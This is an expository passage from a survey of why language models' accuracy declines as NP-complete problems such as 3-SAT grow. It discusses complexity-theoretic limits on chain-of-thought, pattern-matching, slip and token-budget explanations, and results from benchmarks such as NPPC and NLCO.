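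Neither method gives a useful minimum for 3-SAT. Without an added restriction, the information-flow model of Tomlinson and colleagues is permissive enough to solve any problem with about n tokens, so it can't show that any problem needs substantially more. They also note that mathematicians have almost no unconditional proofs that a specific problem takes more than linear time on an ordinary computer. Stronger claims about 3-SAT have to rest on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

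### The step hierarchy

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that no moderate chain length, such as 100 tokens per token of input, is enough for every problem in P. If r(n) is any reasonable chain length that is at least n, and ε is any positive number, then chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) can solve some problem that chains of length r(n) cannot. For example, chains of length n^1.01 can solve problems that chains of length cn can't, however large the constant c is.

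A weaker version of this result follows from the simulations above and the time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, which shows that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Each conversion between chain length and computing time loosens the bound, so this argument only shows that models can solve more problems with chains of length t⁹ than with chains of length t.

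Le and colleagues closed most of this gap with padding, which means adding meaningless symbols to the end of an input. Padding makes the input longer without changing the question, so a chain of the same length is shorter relative to the input. They supposed that raising the chain length from r to r^(1+ε) made no new problems solvable, then used padding to show that the next increase, from r^(1+ε) to r^(1+2ε), would not help either. Repeating the argument up to r⁹ contradicts the weaker result.

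The theorem guarantees that problems with these requirements exist, but it doesn't show that 3-SAT is one of them. It also applies within P, so a token budget set by a fixed rule can eventually be too small even for a problem with a fast algorithm.

### NP-complete problems and polynomial chains

Suppose a transformer with fixed weights solved every 3-SAT instance correctly, using at most nᵏ tokens for some fixed k. An ordinary program could imitate it in about n² + n²ᵏ steps, ignoring small factors. That program would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Unless P = NP, any transformer limited to polynomial-length chains must fail on some 3-SAT instances. Tomlinson and colleagues draw the same conclusion for NP-hard problems in general.

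Conversely, if P = NP, then 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which Merrill and Sabharwal's construction turns into a transformer with polynomial-length chains. Such chains are therefore enough for 3-SAT if and only if P = NP. Whether P = NP was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Five days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had released proofs by their models that VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about calculating polynomials with additions and multiplications.

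The derivation assumes that one set of weights must work for inputs of every length. Li and colleagues use a non-uniform setting, which allows a different transformer for each input length. Polynomial-length chains can then solve every problem in P/poly, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits, with a separate circuit for each input length. This class is larger than P because there is no limit on the effort of designing the circuits. It contains some problems that no single program can solve.

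If NP-complete problems lie outside P/poly, then even using a larger model for each input length would not solve every instance, as long as model size and chain length both grew only polynomially with input length. This version is more relevant to a developer who hopes to handle larger instances by training larger models. Its assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. Most theorists believe it, but it is unproven, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

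Both versions imply only that no polynomial number of tokens is enough for 3-SAT, without giving the number required. The exponential time hypothesis used to fill this gap. It states that for some fixed δ above zero, 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Because a program can imitate a chain in a number of steps roughly equal to the square of the chain's length, the hypothesis would imply chains of at least about 2^(δn/2) tokens. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*.

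The refutation means that for every δ > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps on large enough formulas. The number of steps could still grow faster than any polynomial. For example, 2^(√n) eventually outgrows every polynomial but grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for any fixed δ > 0. Polynomial-length chains therefore still fail unless P = NP, but theory no longer supports the stronger claim that chains for 3-SAT must grow exponentially.

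### Why the theorems do not predict failure points

These results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe growth as instances become arbitrarily large. A finite table could hold the answers for all instances up to any fixed size, so no theorem of this kind can rule out success at 10 or 50 variables. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ possible assignments, while the polynomial n¹⁰ is about 10¹⁷, and n¹⁰ stays larger through 58 variables. A chain of polynomial length could therefore be long enough to try every assignment at the sizes in most published tests.

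Real searches at these sizes are also much shorter than that. A random assignment violates about one clause in eight, so a checker reads about eight clauses on average before finding a violation. Ruling out all 1,024 assignments to ten variables therefore takes roughly 8,000 clause checks, and backtracking search takes far fewer. Even at 50 variables, Crawford and Auton's solver hardly had to branch, so the P versus NP question does not explain a model's failure on such formulas.

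The theorems also concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, a model limited to polynomial-length chains must get some instances wrong, but those instances could be rare. A model could solve 99% of the random formulas in a benchmark at every size without contradicting the theorems. The theorems therefore don't determine the height or slope of an accuracy curve, which is an average over the instances the experimenter generated.

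A trained transformer can also compute far less than the same architecture could with ideal weights. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits apply to every trained model, but their constructions don't show that a model can learn to use its chain effectively. Parity, for example, lies within TC⁰, and some idealised transformers compute it without any chain, but trained transformers consistently struggle with it on long strings unless they write out the steps. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to how precisely the weights must be tuned: small changes ruin the calculation, so training rarely finds them. Similarly, the existence of weights that run backtracking search perfectly doesn't show that any released model has them.

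Finally, the limit on NP-complete problems applies to more than transformers. The derivation assumes only that the chain has polynomial length and that an ordinary computer can work out each step in polynomial time. A conventional SAT solver with a polynomial time limit meets both conditions. So does a person working with pencil and paper, assuming that a computer could simulate each step of the person's reasoning. Unless P = NP, all of them must fail on some large instances, even if they execute their algorithms without mistakes. Failure on large NP-complete instances under a step limit is therefore not enough to show that a language model isn't carrying out an algorithm.

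## Three explanations of the decline and what each predicts

The decline has three possible explanations: models rely on pattern matching, they make mistakes while following a sound procedure, or they run out of tokens or stop too soon.

### Pattern matching

The pattern-matching explanation comes mainly from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The team tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. The list task is an easy special case of an NP-complete problem. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

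Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones. Training on solutions that spelled out every intermediate step gave the same result. A person who has learned long multiplication can apply it to longer numbers, so the team concluded that GPT-3 had not learned the method.

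To find out what it had learned instead, they drew each calculation as a graph that links every intermediate result to the results it depends on. They then counted how often pieces of each test calculation had appeared in the training data, and found that they had appeared much more often when the model got the question right. Dziri and colleagues call this "linearized subgraph matching", meaning that the model recalls familiar pieces of calculations and strings them together. They also found that 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications came with at least one error in the written working, so those answers can't have depended entirely on it.

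The frequency result is a correlation, and a model that had partly learned a procedure might also execute familiar pieces more reliably. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. Hazra and colleagues later made a similar case about four of the five models they tested on 3-SAT, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because accuracy dropped on formulas where statistical shortcuts help little. They thought the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

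### Slips in a sound procedure

Suppose a procedure needs T(n) steps on an instance of size n, and each step goes wrong with probability e, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance that the first step is right is 1 − e, the chance that the first two are right is (1 − e)², and so on. If a single error ruins the answer, accuracy is

p(n) = (1 − e)^T(n)

The table uses an error rate of one in a thousand (e = 0.001) for two procedures. The number of steps grows in proportion to n in one and doubles with each extra variable in the other.

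| Instance size n | Accuracy with 20n steps | Accuracy with 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 77% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 12 | 79% | 2% |
| 50 | 37% | 0% |

In the last column, accuracy collapses between 8 and 12 variables even though every step is as reliable as before, so a constant error rate per step can produce a sudden collapse.

Accuracy falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, which is 693 steps when e = 0.001. The procedure with 20n steps therefore has a failure point of about n = 35, and the one with 2ⁿ steps has a failure point of about n = 9.4. Cutting e by a factor of ten raises the first procedure's failure point to about 347 but the second's to only 12.8. On a task that requires exponential search, a much more reliable model may therefore look only slightly better.

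Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and argue that many apparent failures of reasoning are failures of execution. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a list of words, and asked for a running total, which required no planning or factual knowledge. When the models could reason before answering, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words in one response with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If errors were independent, those figures would imply error rates of about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 540 per word.

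The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues found that errors can make further errors more likely. They inserted wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, and its later accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not. Where this effect occurs, accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts.

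Another explanation is that attention is slightly imprecise at every position, and the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated imprecision crosses a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose this in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and list reversal, and found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the results poorly. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions, accuracy on a task of length L is 1 − exp(−1/(rL²)). The table compares this curve with the slip model for a procedure whose steps grow in proportion to length, with both set to 50% accuracy at length 100.

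| Task length | Independent slips | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accumulating error keeps accuracy high for longer and then makes it fall more steeply, even though the number of steps grows only linearly.

Raju and Netrapalli put an explicit algorithm in the prompt for two of the tasks, the list task from *Faith and Fate* and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Accuracy still fell as their formula predicts, although the models didn't have to work out a method, which favours slips over a failure of reasoning. A result on ordinary addition suggests otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was erratic and didn't fit the formula at all, but it fitted well once the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been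 using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which is closer to a collection of tricks than to one general procedure. None of their tasks involves search, so the formula may not hold for 3-SAT.

Self-correction can keep accuracy from falling to zero as errors accumulate. Suppose a model has a chance e of making an error at each step and, once it has made one, a chance h of correcting it at each later step. Accuracy then settles at h/(h + e), where new errors and corrections balance. With e = 0.001 and h = 0.004, it levels off at 80%. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues proved a bound of this form but assumed that models recover only by luck, which makes h tiny and the eventual accuracy close to zero. The paper is therefore also a source for the slip explanation.

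How often models recover probably depends on the kind of error. A proposed assignment for a 3-SAT formula is easy to check, so a model can notice that it violates a clause and try again. If the model wrongly closes a branch of the search, it normally won't return to that branch. Correcting errors should therefore preserve accuracy better when a model has to find a solution than when it has to determine that none exists. *OMEGA* (2025), which tested models on mathematics problems with adjustable complexity, found that even when models checked their work, they sometimes cycled through wrong lines of reasoning without converging.

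In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues object to applying the formula to every token. They cite earlier studies suggesting that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that errors in the other tokens are rare and mostly harmless. If the number of important decisions grows slowly with length, accuracy should fall slowly too. That number may grow slowly in ordinary prose, but in an exhaustive search it grows with the search tree.

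### Running out of steps or stopping early

Suppose a search visits bⁿ nodes (points where it tries a value for a variable) and writes c tokens at each. It fits within a budget of B tokens if c × bⁿ is at most B. Taking logarithms gives the largest size it can finish:

n_max = ln(B/c) / ln(b)

A budget of 64,000 tokens at 40 tokens per node allows 1,600 nodes. If each extra variable doubles the tree (b = 2), the search can handle instances of up to about 10.6 variables. If each extra variable grows the tree by 30% (b = 1.3), the limit is about 28. Doubling the budget adds one variable in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Accuracy falls gradually with size because real instances of the same size need different numbers of nodes. If they all needed the same number, accuracy would drop from 100% to zero at the limit.

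The growth factor b matters far more than the token budget. On hard random 3-SAT formulas, the number of branch points in Crawford and Auton's solver doubled with about every 20 extra variables, which makes b about 1.035. At 40 tokens per branch point, the budget allows 1,600 branch points, enough for that solver to handle an average formula with just over 200 variables. A model would need many more than 40 tokens to reproduce the solver's work at each branch point, but even at 4,000 tokens each, the same budget would allow 16 branch points, enough for an average formula with about 75 variables. A model that runs out of tokens at 10 or 20 variables is therefore searching much less efficiently than the solver, or not searching in the same way.

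*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the puzzle-solving paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, applies similar arithmetic to the Tower of Hanoi. With N discs, the puzzle takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs. Lawsen acknowledges that most of the models failed before nine discs, but attributes this to their stopping early, and quotes one that broke off its list of moves to avoid making the answer too long.

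Stopping early is harder to test than hitting a limit, because the value of B in the formula is unknown. Omitted steps in a model's output are one sign that it stopped early. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of increasing length. At higher step counts, most errors came from models leaving the procedure incomplete rather than from wrong arithmetic.

### Predictions that differ

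The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes something other than size.

| Test | Pattern matching | Slips | Running out or stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger token budget | Little gain | Little gain, unless the model uses the extra tokens for checking | The failure point rises by ln 2/ln b per doubling, if the model uses the extra tokens |
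| Relabelled or reworded instances | Accuracy falls when the wording is less familiar | Little change, unless single steps become harder | Little change, unless the reasoning becomes longer |
| Equal-sized instances of different solver difficulty | Accuracy follows surface features, such as the number of clauses | Accuracy falls as the procedure needs more steps | Token use rises with difficulty, and failures begin near the limit |
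| Tasks with fast algorithms | Accuracy falls beyond the sizes common in training | Accuracy falls gradually | No decline until the written work fills the budget or the model stops early |
| Type of failure | Confident wrong answers | Confident wrong answers, with a traceable error | Unfinished answers or admitted failure |

Results with larger token budgets suggest that a shortage of tokens is not the only cause of the decline. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on more complex instances of problems such as Sudoku, SAT and graph colouring, models with large budgets sometimes wrote longer reasoning that was still invalid. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that extra tokens did not rescue runs that were failing to converge on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.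 AIME problems have no adjustable size, so this result is only indirect evidence about larger instances.

Cutting the token budget is a less informative test than raising it, because a model can score lower with interrupted reasoning than with none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when the experimenters cut off its reasoning at half the usual length, and 53% when it wrote no reasoning. The drop after the cut therefore doesn't show that the model was short of tokens at full length.

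Tests that compare instances of equal size assume that the instances that are hard for the solver are also hard for the model's procedure. Verma found that in eight of twelve combinations of model and formula type, the correlation between the model's token use and the solver's effort was weaker than 0.3. This is evidence against the models running a search like the solver's, but they could be following some other procedure, such as the few local trials that Wu and colleagues suggest for subset sum.

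Exponential search can't explain a decline on tasks that have fast algorithms. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When the models added up lists of numbers, an exponential decline fitted their accuracy well, with a decay scale of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. The slip model predicts this shape when the number of steps grows in proportion to problem size. Under that model, these decay scales correspond to error rates of about 1 in 26 and 1 in 364 per number. But Laber and colleagues stopped each answer at 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, so some of the decline could come from the token limit.

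### How a SAT solver fails

A SAT solver with a time limit also fails on some large formulas, but it then reports that it has no answer. Apart from software bugs, it never labels a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

Language models also give wrong answers, which running out of time alone would not cause. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested reasoning models on colouring eight-node graphs with four colours. For nearly every model, the most common error was to answer that a colourable graph could not be coloured. In many of these cases, the model's output included an edge that was not in the prompt. When the prompt described the task as graph colouring, DeepSeek-R1 made this error 39 times, and in 33 of those cases its answer would have been correct if the invented edges had existed. This suggests that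 its reasoning was mostly sound but used an incorrectly recalled graph. By contrast, invented edges explain only 17 of 143 errors by Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting.

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) distinguishes choosing an unsuitable algorithm from executing one badly and from misremembering the graph. Bad execution and misremembering are slips, but a model that chooses an algorithm that can't solve the problem has no sound procedure to execute.

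Models also often admit that they have failed. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, sorted 900 reasoning traces from DeepSeek V3.2. The model solved the puzzle in 308, openly gave up in 464 and failed in some other way in 128. It never gave up before about 22,000 tokens, and on average it did so after 42,000, roughly twice the length of a successful trace. We would expect this pattern if the model were running out of space to reason. However, the model also writes longer traces and gives up more often on harder puzzles, so difficulty could explain the pattern instead.

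A confident wrong answer doesn't rule out a shortage of tokens either, because a model that has nearly used up its budget may guess. Most tests give a guess some chance of scoring but give no credit for admitting failure.

### Competence and performance

Under both the slip and budget explanations, a model has a procedure that its answers on large instances don't show. Both rely on the distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, and performance, which is what the speaker says. Someone who knows English grammar can still lose track of a long sentence.

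Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets it in an experiment. They say a competent system might fail because the test demands an unrelated skill, or because the system gets too little computation, like a student doing a long calculation without pen and paper. One mechanism may also interfere with another. For example, small networks trained on modular arithmetic ("clock arithmetic") can contain a general method while memorised answers still disrupt their output.

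The distinction between competence and performance applies to success as well as failure. A giant table of memorised sums would perform well on those sums without being competent at addition. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also asks whether it is fair to overlook performance errors in people but not in models.

One objection to this distinction is that it can excuse any failure. If a critic can always blame a wrong answer on a slip or a limit, no result could count against the claim that the model has a procedure. The objection is serious for NP-hard problems, because slips or limits could each reduce accuracy to zero at quite small sizes.

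One way to test these explanations is to measure the supposed cause separately. If a language model's error rate on single steps is 0.001, the slip model predicts 82% accuracy on a 200-step task, so a score of 5% would refute the slip model. A defender could still add accumulating error to explain the score, but each addition makes the explanation harder to test. The budget model can be checked in a similar way because it predicts how far the failure point should move when the budget doubles.

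The size of the error rate matters too. With an error rate of 0.2 per step, a model would complete ten steps correctly only 11% of the time, so saying that it would succeed "without slips" would reveal little about it. Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining the model's internal mechanisms, which may show directly whether it has a general method. Outside researchers can't do this with most commercial models because the companies don't release the weights.

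In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) give a falsifiable definition of competence, which requires a model to answer correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording of a problem that follows one rule. They used descriptions of 4 to 1,024 named people standing in a line and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it got both the original and an equivalent rewording right in only 56.8% of pairs.

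This definition meets the objection but is very strict. A single mistake violates the condition, so a model that follows a sound procedure with a tiny error rate fails the test just as a pattern matcher does. Jiang and Zhai accept that a failure on their test doesn't identify its internal cause.

Scoring finished answers separately from unfinished ones can help identify the cause. Jiang and Zhai ran Qwen3.5-27B on the same task with reasoning on and a 24,000-token budget. Its finished answers were 100% correct on the original questions and 99.6% correct on the rewordings. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered those scores to 87.0% and 79.1%. Nearly all of its failures were therefore unfinished answers, as the budget explanation predicts.

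## Benchmarks that raise instance size across many problems

If accuracy falls on larger instances of one problem, the cause could be peculiar to that problem, so several teams have written generators for many problems and increased the instance size for each. Their benchmarks differ in what counts as a correct answer and in how the teams chose the sizes, and both affect how steep the decline looks.

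### Tasks sorted by complexity class

*NPHardEval* (Fan, Hua and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, has nine tasks in three groups. The tasks in P are searching a sorted list, finding the shortest path through a graph, and counting the fewest single-character edits that turn one string into another. The NP-complete tasks are the yes/no versions of the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring, plus the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit). The NP-hard tasks are the optimisation versions of the first two and a meeting-scheduling problem. Each task has ten levels of difficulty with ten questions per level, for a total of 900 questions. The team planned to replace the questions every month so that models could not score well by memorising them.

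The study tested twelve models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and small open models such as Mistral-7b. None was a reasoning model. Jiang and colleagues later cited the benchmark as reporting that language models rarely solve combinatorial optimisation problems, which ask for the best selection or arrangement of a set of items.

Ten questions per level are too few to locate a failure point. A model that solves five of them could have a true accuracy between about 24% and 76%. It is also doubtful that the three groups rank problems by difficulty. The yes/no and optimisation versions of the travelling salesman problem involve much the same search, and Wu and colleagues found that sorting a list can take a model more text than solving an NP-hard problem of the same length.

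*NPHardEval* also includes a test meant to distinguish learning from mimicry. It puts solved examples in the prompt, then poses questions from the same task at other difficulty levels. The premise is that a model that learned the procedure from the examples should cope with any level, while one that copied the form of the solutions might fail. Failure on harder questions is weak evidence of copying, because a model with a sound procedure and a small error rate per step also fails more often as the number of steps grows. Failure on questions easier than the examples would be stronger evidence, since such errors should be rarer there.

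### Twelve NP-complete problems at ten levels

NPPC, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, covers 25 NP-complete problems, and they tested models on 12 of them. They left out problems in P because a model with access to code could solve them directly, and NP-hard optimisation problems because a program cannot always check the answers quickly. For each problem and level, they generated three batches of 30 instances and used a program to check each proposed solution against the constraints. With 90 instances, a score of 50% has a confidence interval of about 40% to 60%, much narrower than in the earlier benchmark.

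The table gives the sizes for six of the problems and the accuracy of three models at the top level. In three-dimensional matching, the model must choose triples that use every element of three sets exactly once. In the superstring problem, the model must find a short string that contains every string on a list. In the bandwidth problem, the model must place the nodes of a graph in a line so that no edge joins two nodes more than a set number of places apart.

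| Problem | Level 1 | Level 10 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 80 variables | 13% | 2% | 12% |
| Travelling salesman | 5 cities | 40 cities | 0% | 6% | 7% |
| Three-colouring | 5 nodes | 30 nodes | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Three-dimensional matching | 4 elements per set | 60 elements per set | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Superstring | prompt of modest length | prompt of over 50,000 tokens | 13% | 74% | 0% |
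| Bandwidth | 3 nodes | 8 nodes | 7% | 2% | 8% |

At the top level, accuracy was around 10% or below for most combinations of model and problem. Yang and colleagues say this of every model, but o3-mini kept between 18% and 29% on five of the twelve problems. The largest exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the superstring problem. Its accuracy dropped to 51% at level 4, climbed to 88% at level 8 and ended at 74%, so the ten levels were not in order of difficulty for that model. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the model's ability to handle long prompts.

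DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score but was not the best on every problem. Its failure point on 3-SAT was between 60 and 70 variables, while Claude's was between 25 and 30, but Claude did far better on the superstring problem. If the models shared one general search method and differed only in reliability, their ranking would be more consistent across problems. The changes in ranking suggest that the models' skills are at least partly specific to each problem.

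The 3-SAT results are the most informative about why accuracy declines, because each level adds variables and changes nothing else about the task.

| Variables | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 94% |
| 20 | 99% | 72% | 62% | 43% |
| 30 | 97% | 82% | 36% | 9% |
| 40 | 91% | 71% | 19% | 1% |
| 50 | 83% | 60% | 14% | 1% |
| 60 | 64% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
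| 70 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| 80 | 13% | 12% | 2% | 0% |

These formulas have as many clauses as variables, so their clause density is 1, far below the hard region near 4.27. An 80-variable formula typically has around 10¹⁹ satisfying assignments, and a simple method finds one without any search. Each variable appears three times on average, and about a third of the variables appear only with a "not" or only without one. Setting these variables to satisfy their clauses never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Removing the satisfied clauses leaves more variables that appear in only one form, and repeating the step usually solves the whole formula. An exponential search tree therefore can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 fell from 97% at 30 variables to 13% at 80.

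Slips alone don't fit R1's curve well either. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of variables, and accuracy is 50% at 63 variables, independent slips predict 64% at 40 variables and 41% at 80. The accumulating-error formula of Raju and Netrapalli predicts 82% and 35%. R1 scored 91% and 13%, a steeper drop than either. Even if the steps grew with the square of the number of variables, independent slips would predict 76% and 33%. Stopping early is one possible explanation for the steeper drop, since Yang and colleagues found that R1's token use first rises with difficulty and then falls. The token limit is less likely to be the full explanation for the benchmark's models, because raising it from 7,500 to 32,768 tokens did not significantly improve QwQ-32B's success rate.

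Some of the errors have nothing to do with instance size. In the vertex cover problem, a model has to choose a limited number of nodes so that every edge touches at least one of them. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 74% of the four-node instances and 91% of the 16-node ones. In three-dimensional matching, o3-mini solved 63% of the smallest instances and 86% of the next size up. A model that could not carry out the procedure would hardly do better on larger instances, so something else, such as careless mistakes or the answer format, must have caused some of the errors on the small ones.

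The bandwidth problem was hard for every model, even though its instances are small. Eight nodes have only 40,320 orderings, yet at the top level none of the ten models solved more than 8% of the instances. The models also scored much alike, although they differed widely on other problems. At level 7, with six nodes, GPT-4o-mini solved 46% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 59%. Yang and colleagues suggest that no model was familiar with the problem, which would favour pattern matching as the explanation. But a reasoning model could try a good share of the orderings of six nodes within its budget, even if it had never seen the problem. The models and the checking program may also have used different conventions for the answer. A list of numbers can give the nodes in order or give each node's position, and for small graphs the same list often satisfies the limit under both readings. Confusion between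 the two would make every model's accuracy fall with size, however well it reasoned.

Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 without adding newer models, partly due to cost. Running the full set cost about $10 for GPT-4o-mini and $522 for o3-mini, because reasoning models write much more text.

### Levels set with the help of model scores

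Yang and colleagues chose the ten levels partly by looking at how language models performed, aiming for success above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. Two of the models they used for this, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, were also among the models they tested. One could object that failure at level 10 is not a finding, because the level was chosen to be one at which models fail.

Yang and colleagues reply that model scores did not define difficulty. They first set the sizes by hand, using what is known about each problem. For example, they ranked 100 variables with 100 clauses above five of each, which is an uncontroversial ordering. They then used the scores to rank similar settings when the order wasn't obvious, and to check that the range was neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart.

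The reply works for problems with one obvious measure of size. The 3-SAT levels rise in order from 5 variables to 80, so a reader can plot accuracy against the number of variables instead of the level. Calibration can decide where that plot ends, but it can't make accuracy fall as the number of variables grows. The headline figure of 10%, however, does depend on where the team stopped. They stopped raising the level of the superstring problem because the other models were already doing badly, although Claude still solved most instances.

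The reply is weaker where two numbers change at once. In the bandwidth problem, level 4 has six nodes and level 5 has five, with a tighter limit on how far apart neighbours may be. The node count keeps rising and falling until level 10. Because these levels were ordered largely by judgement and model scores, a smooth decline is partly built in. The ordering doesn't guarantee a smooth decline for every model, however. On bin packing (fitting items into containers of fixed capacity), o3-mini's score rose from 17% at level 8 to 42% at level 9.

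Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the levels with a conventional solver because, they explain, instances that are hard for a solver need not be hard for a language model. Verma's later results agree. But one of their reasons is that language models rely on pattern recognition and learned rules of thumb, while solvers search systematically. This makes an assumption about how language models solve these problems, which a size sweep might help to test.

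### Planning problems in everyday language

NLCO, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, requires the best solution instead of any valid one. It covers 43 optimisation problems, with 50 instances of each problem at each of three sizes, or 6,450 in all. The team took the data from libraries used to test conventional solvers and cut each instance down, for example by sampling 20 nodes from a 200-node graph. A solver supplied the reference answer. GPT-5-mini wrote a short story around each problem, such as one about a postmaster planning delivery runs, and checked that the story kept the original constraints and objective. The model under test had to answer without writing code or calling a solver.

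Even the instances labelled "large" are modest in size. Travelling salesman instances have 16 to 25 stops, bin-packing instances have 21 to 30 items, and job-shop instances have 9 to 12 jobs on five or six machines. An answer counts as optimal if it is feasible and matches the solver's value. The table lists the six best models, all with reasoning switched on, and one small open model with and without it.

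| Model | Optimal, small | Optimal, medium | Optimal, large | Feasible, large | Mean tokens, small | Mean tokens, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.6% | 76.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% | 16,993 | 27,700 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.9% | 72.8% | 57.2% | 95.5% | 6,573 | 16,646 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.2% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 92.9% | 9,262 | 19,403 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 88.7% | 70.9% | 53.4% | 83.7% | 6,582 | 16,641 |
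| o4-mini | 89.3% | 70.7% | 53.1% | 92.5% | 9,544 | 23,426 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 70.4% | 53.0% | 93.2% | 10,755 | 20,590 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 69.9% | 42.4% | 25.5% | 69.4% | 8,929 | 12,351 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 38.7% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 48.9% | 2,492 | 3,328 |

The six best models come from five companies and have almost the same curves, each losing between 30 and 37 percentage points from small instances to large ones. Reasoning matters more than which of these models is used. It more than tripled Qwen3-14B's score on large instances.

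Feasibility declines less than optimality as instances grow because a model can confirm that a plan is feasible by going through it once, whereas confirming that it is optimal requires ruling out every better plan. Most of GPT-5.1's additional failures on large instances were valid but suboptimal answers, which rose from 8% of small instances to 38% of large ones, while invalid answers rose only from about 1% to 4.5%.

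This suggests that the model searches incompletely rather than losing track of the data, since losing track should also make it break more constraints. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that adds up a cost wrongly when comparing two valid plans can also submit one that is not the best.

Token use also hints at what the models do. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips and 25 allow about 3 × 10²³, yet GPT-5.1 wrote only two and a half times as much on the large instances as on the small ones. It can't have been checking every trip, and a conventional exact search would normally also need far more steps at the larger size. Building one good plan and then trying a few improvements would produce this pattern of little extra text, nearly constant feasibility and a falling share of optimal answers. This is a real procedure, but it wouldn't give the right answer at every size.

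Jiang and colleagues also compared types of problem, averaging over all three sizes. GPT-5.1 found the best answer 94% of the time on problems about choosing a set, such as picking the fewest nodes that together neighbour all the others. It did so 75% of the time on problems about numbers and assignments, and 58% on problems whose answer is a path, tour or tree. They suggest that these last problems require the model to keep a whole structure consistent. However, problems of the same nominal size also differ in how many candidate answers they have. There are about 34 million ways to choose a subset of 25 items, compared with 3 × 10²³ round trips through 25 cities.

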